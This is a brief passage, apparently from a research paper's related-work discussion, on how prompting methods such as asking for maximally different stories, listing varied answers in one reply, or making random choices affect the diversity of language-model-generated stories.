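Asking a model for something different may not be enough to get varied stories. D K and Hatzel showed models all the earlier stories for a prompt and told them to write one as different as possible, but the results still resembled one another much more than human stories did. Their measure is relative, though, so it could miss an increase in variety that all the models shared. Geng and colleagues found that asking for a list of different answers in one reply worked better than most other methods, though less well than random choices. Random choices take longer because the model has to list options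 for every decision before it starts writing the story.
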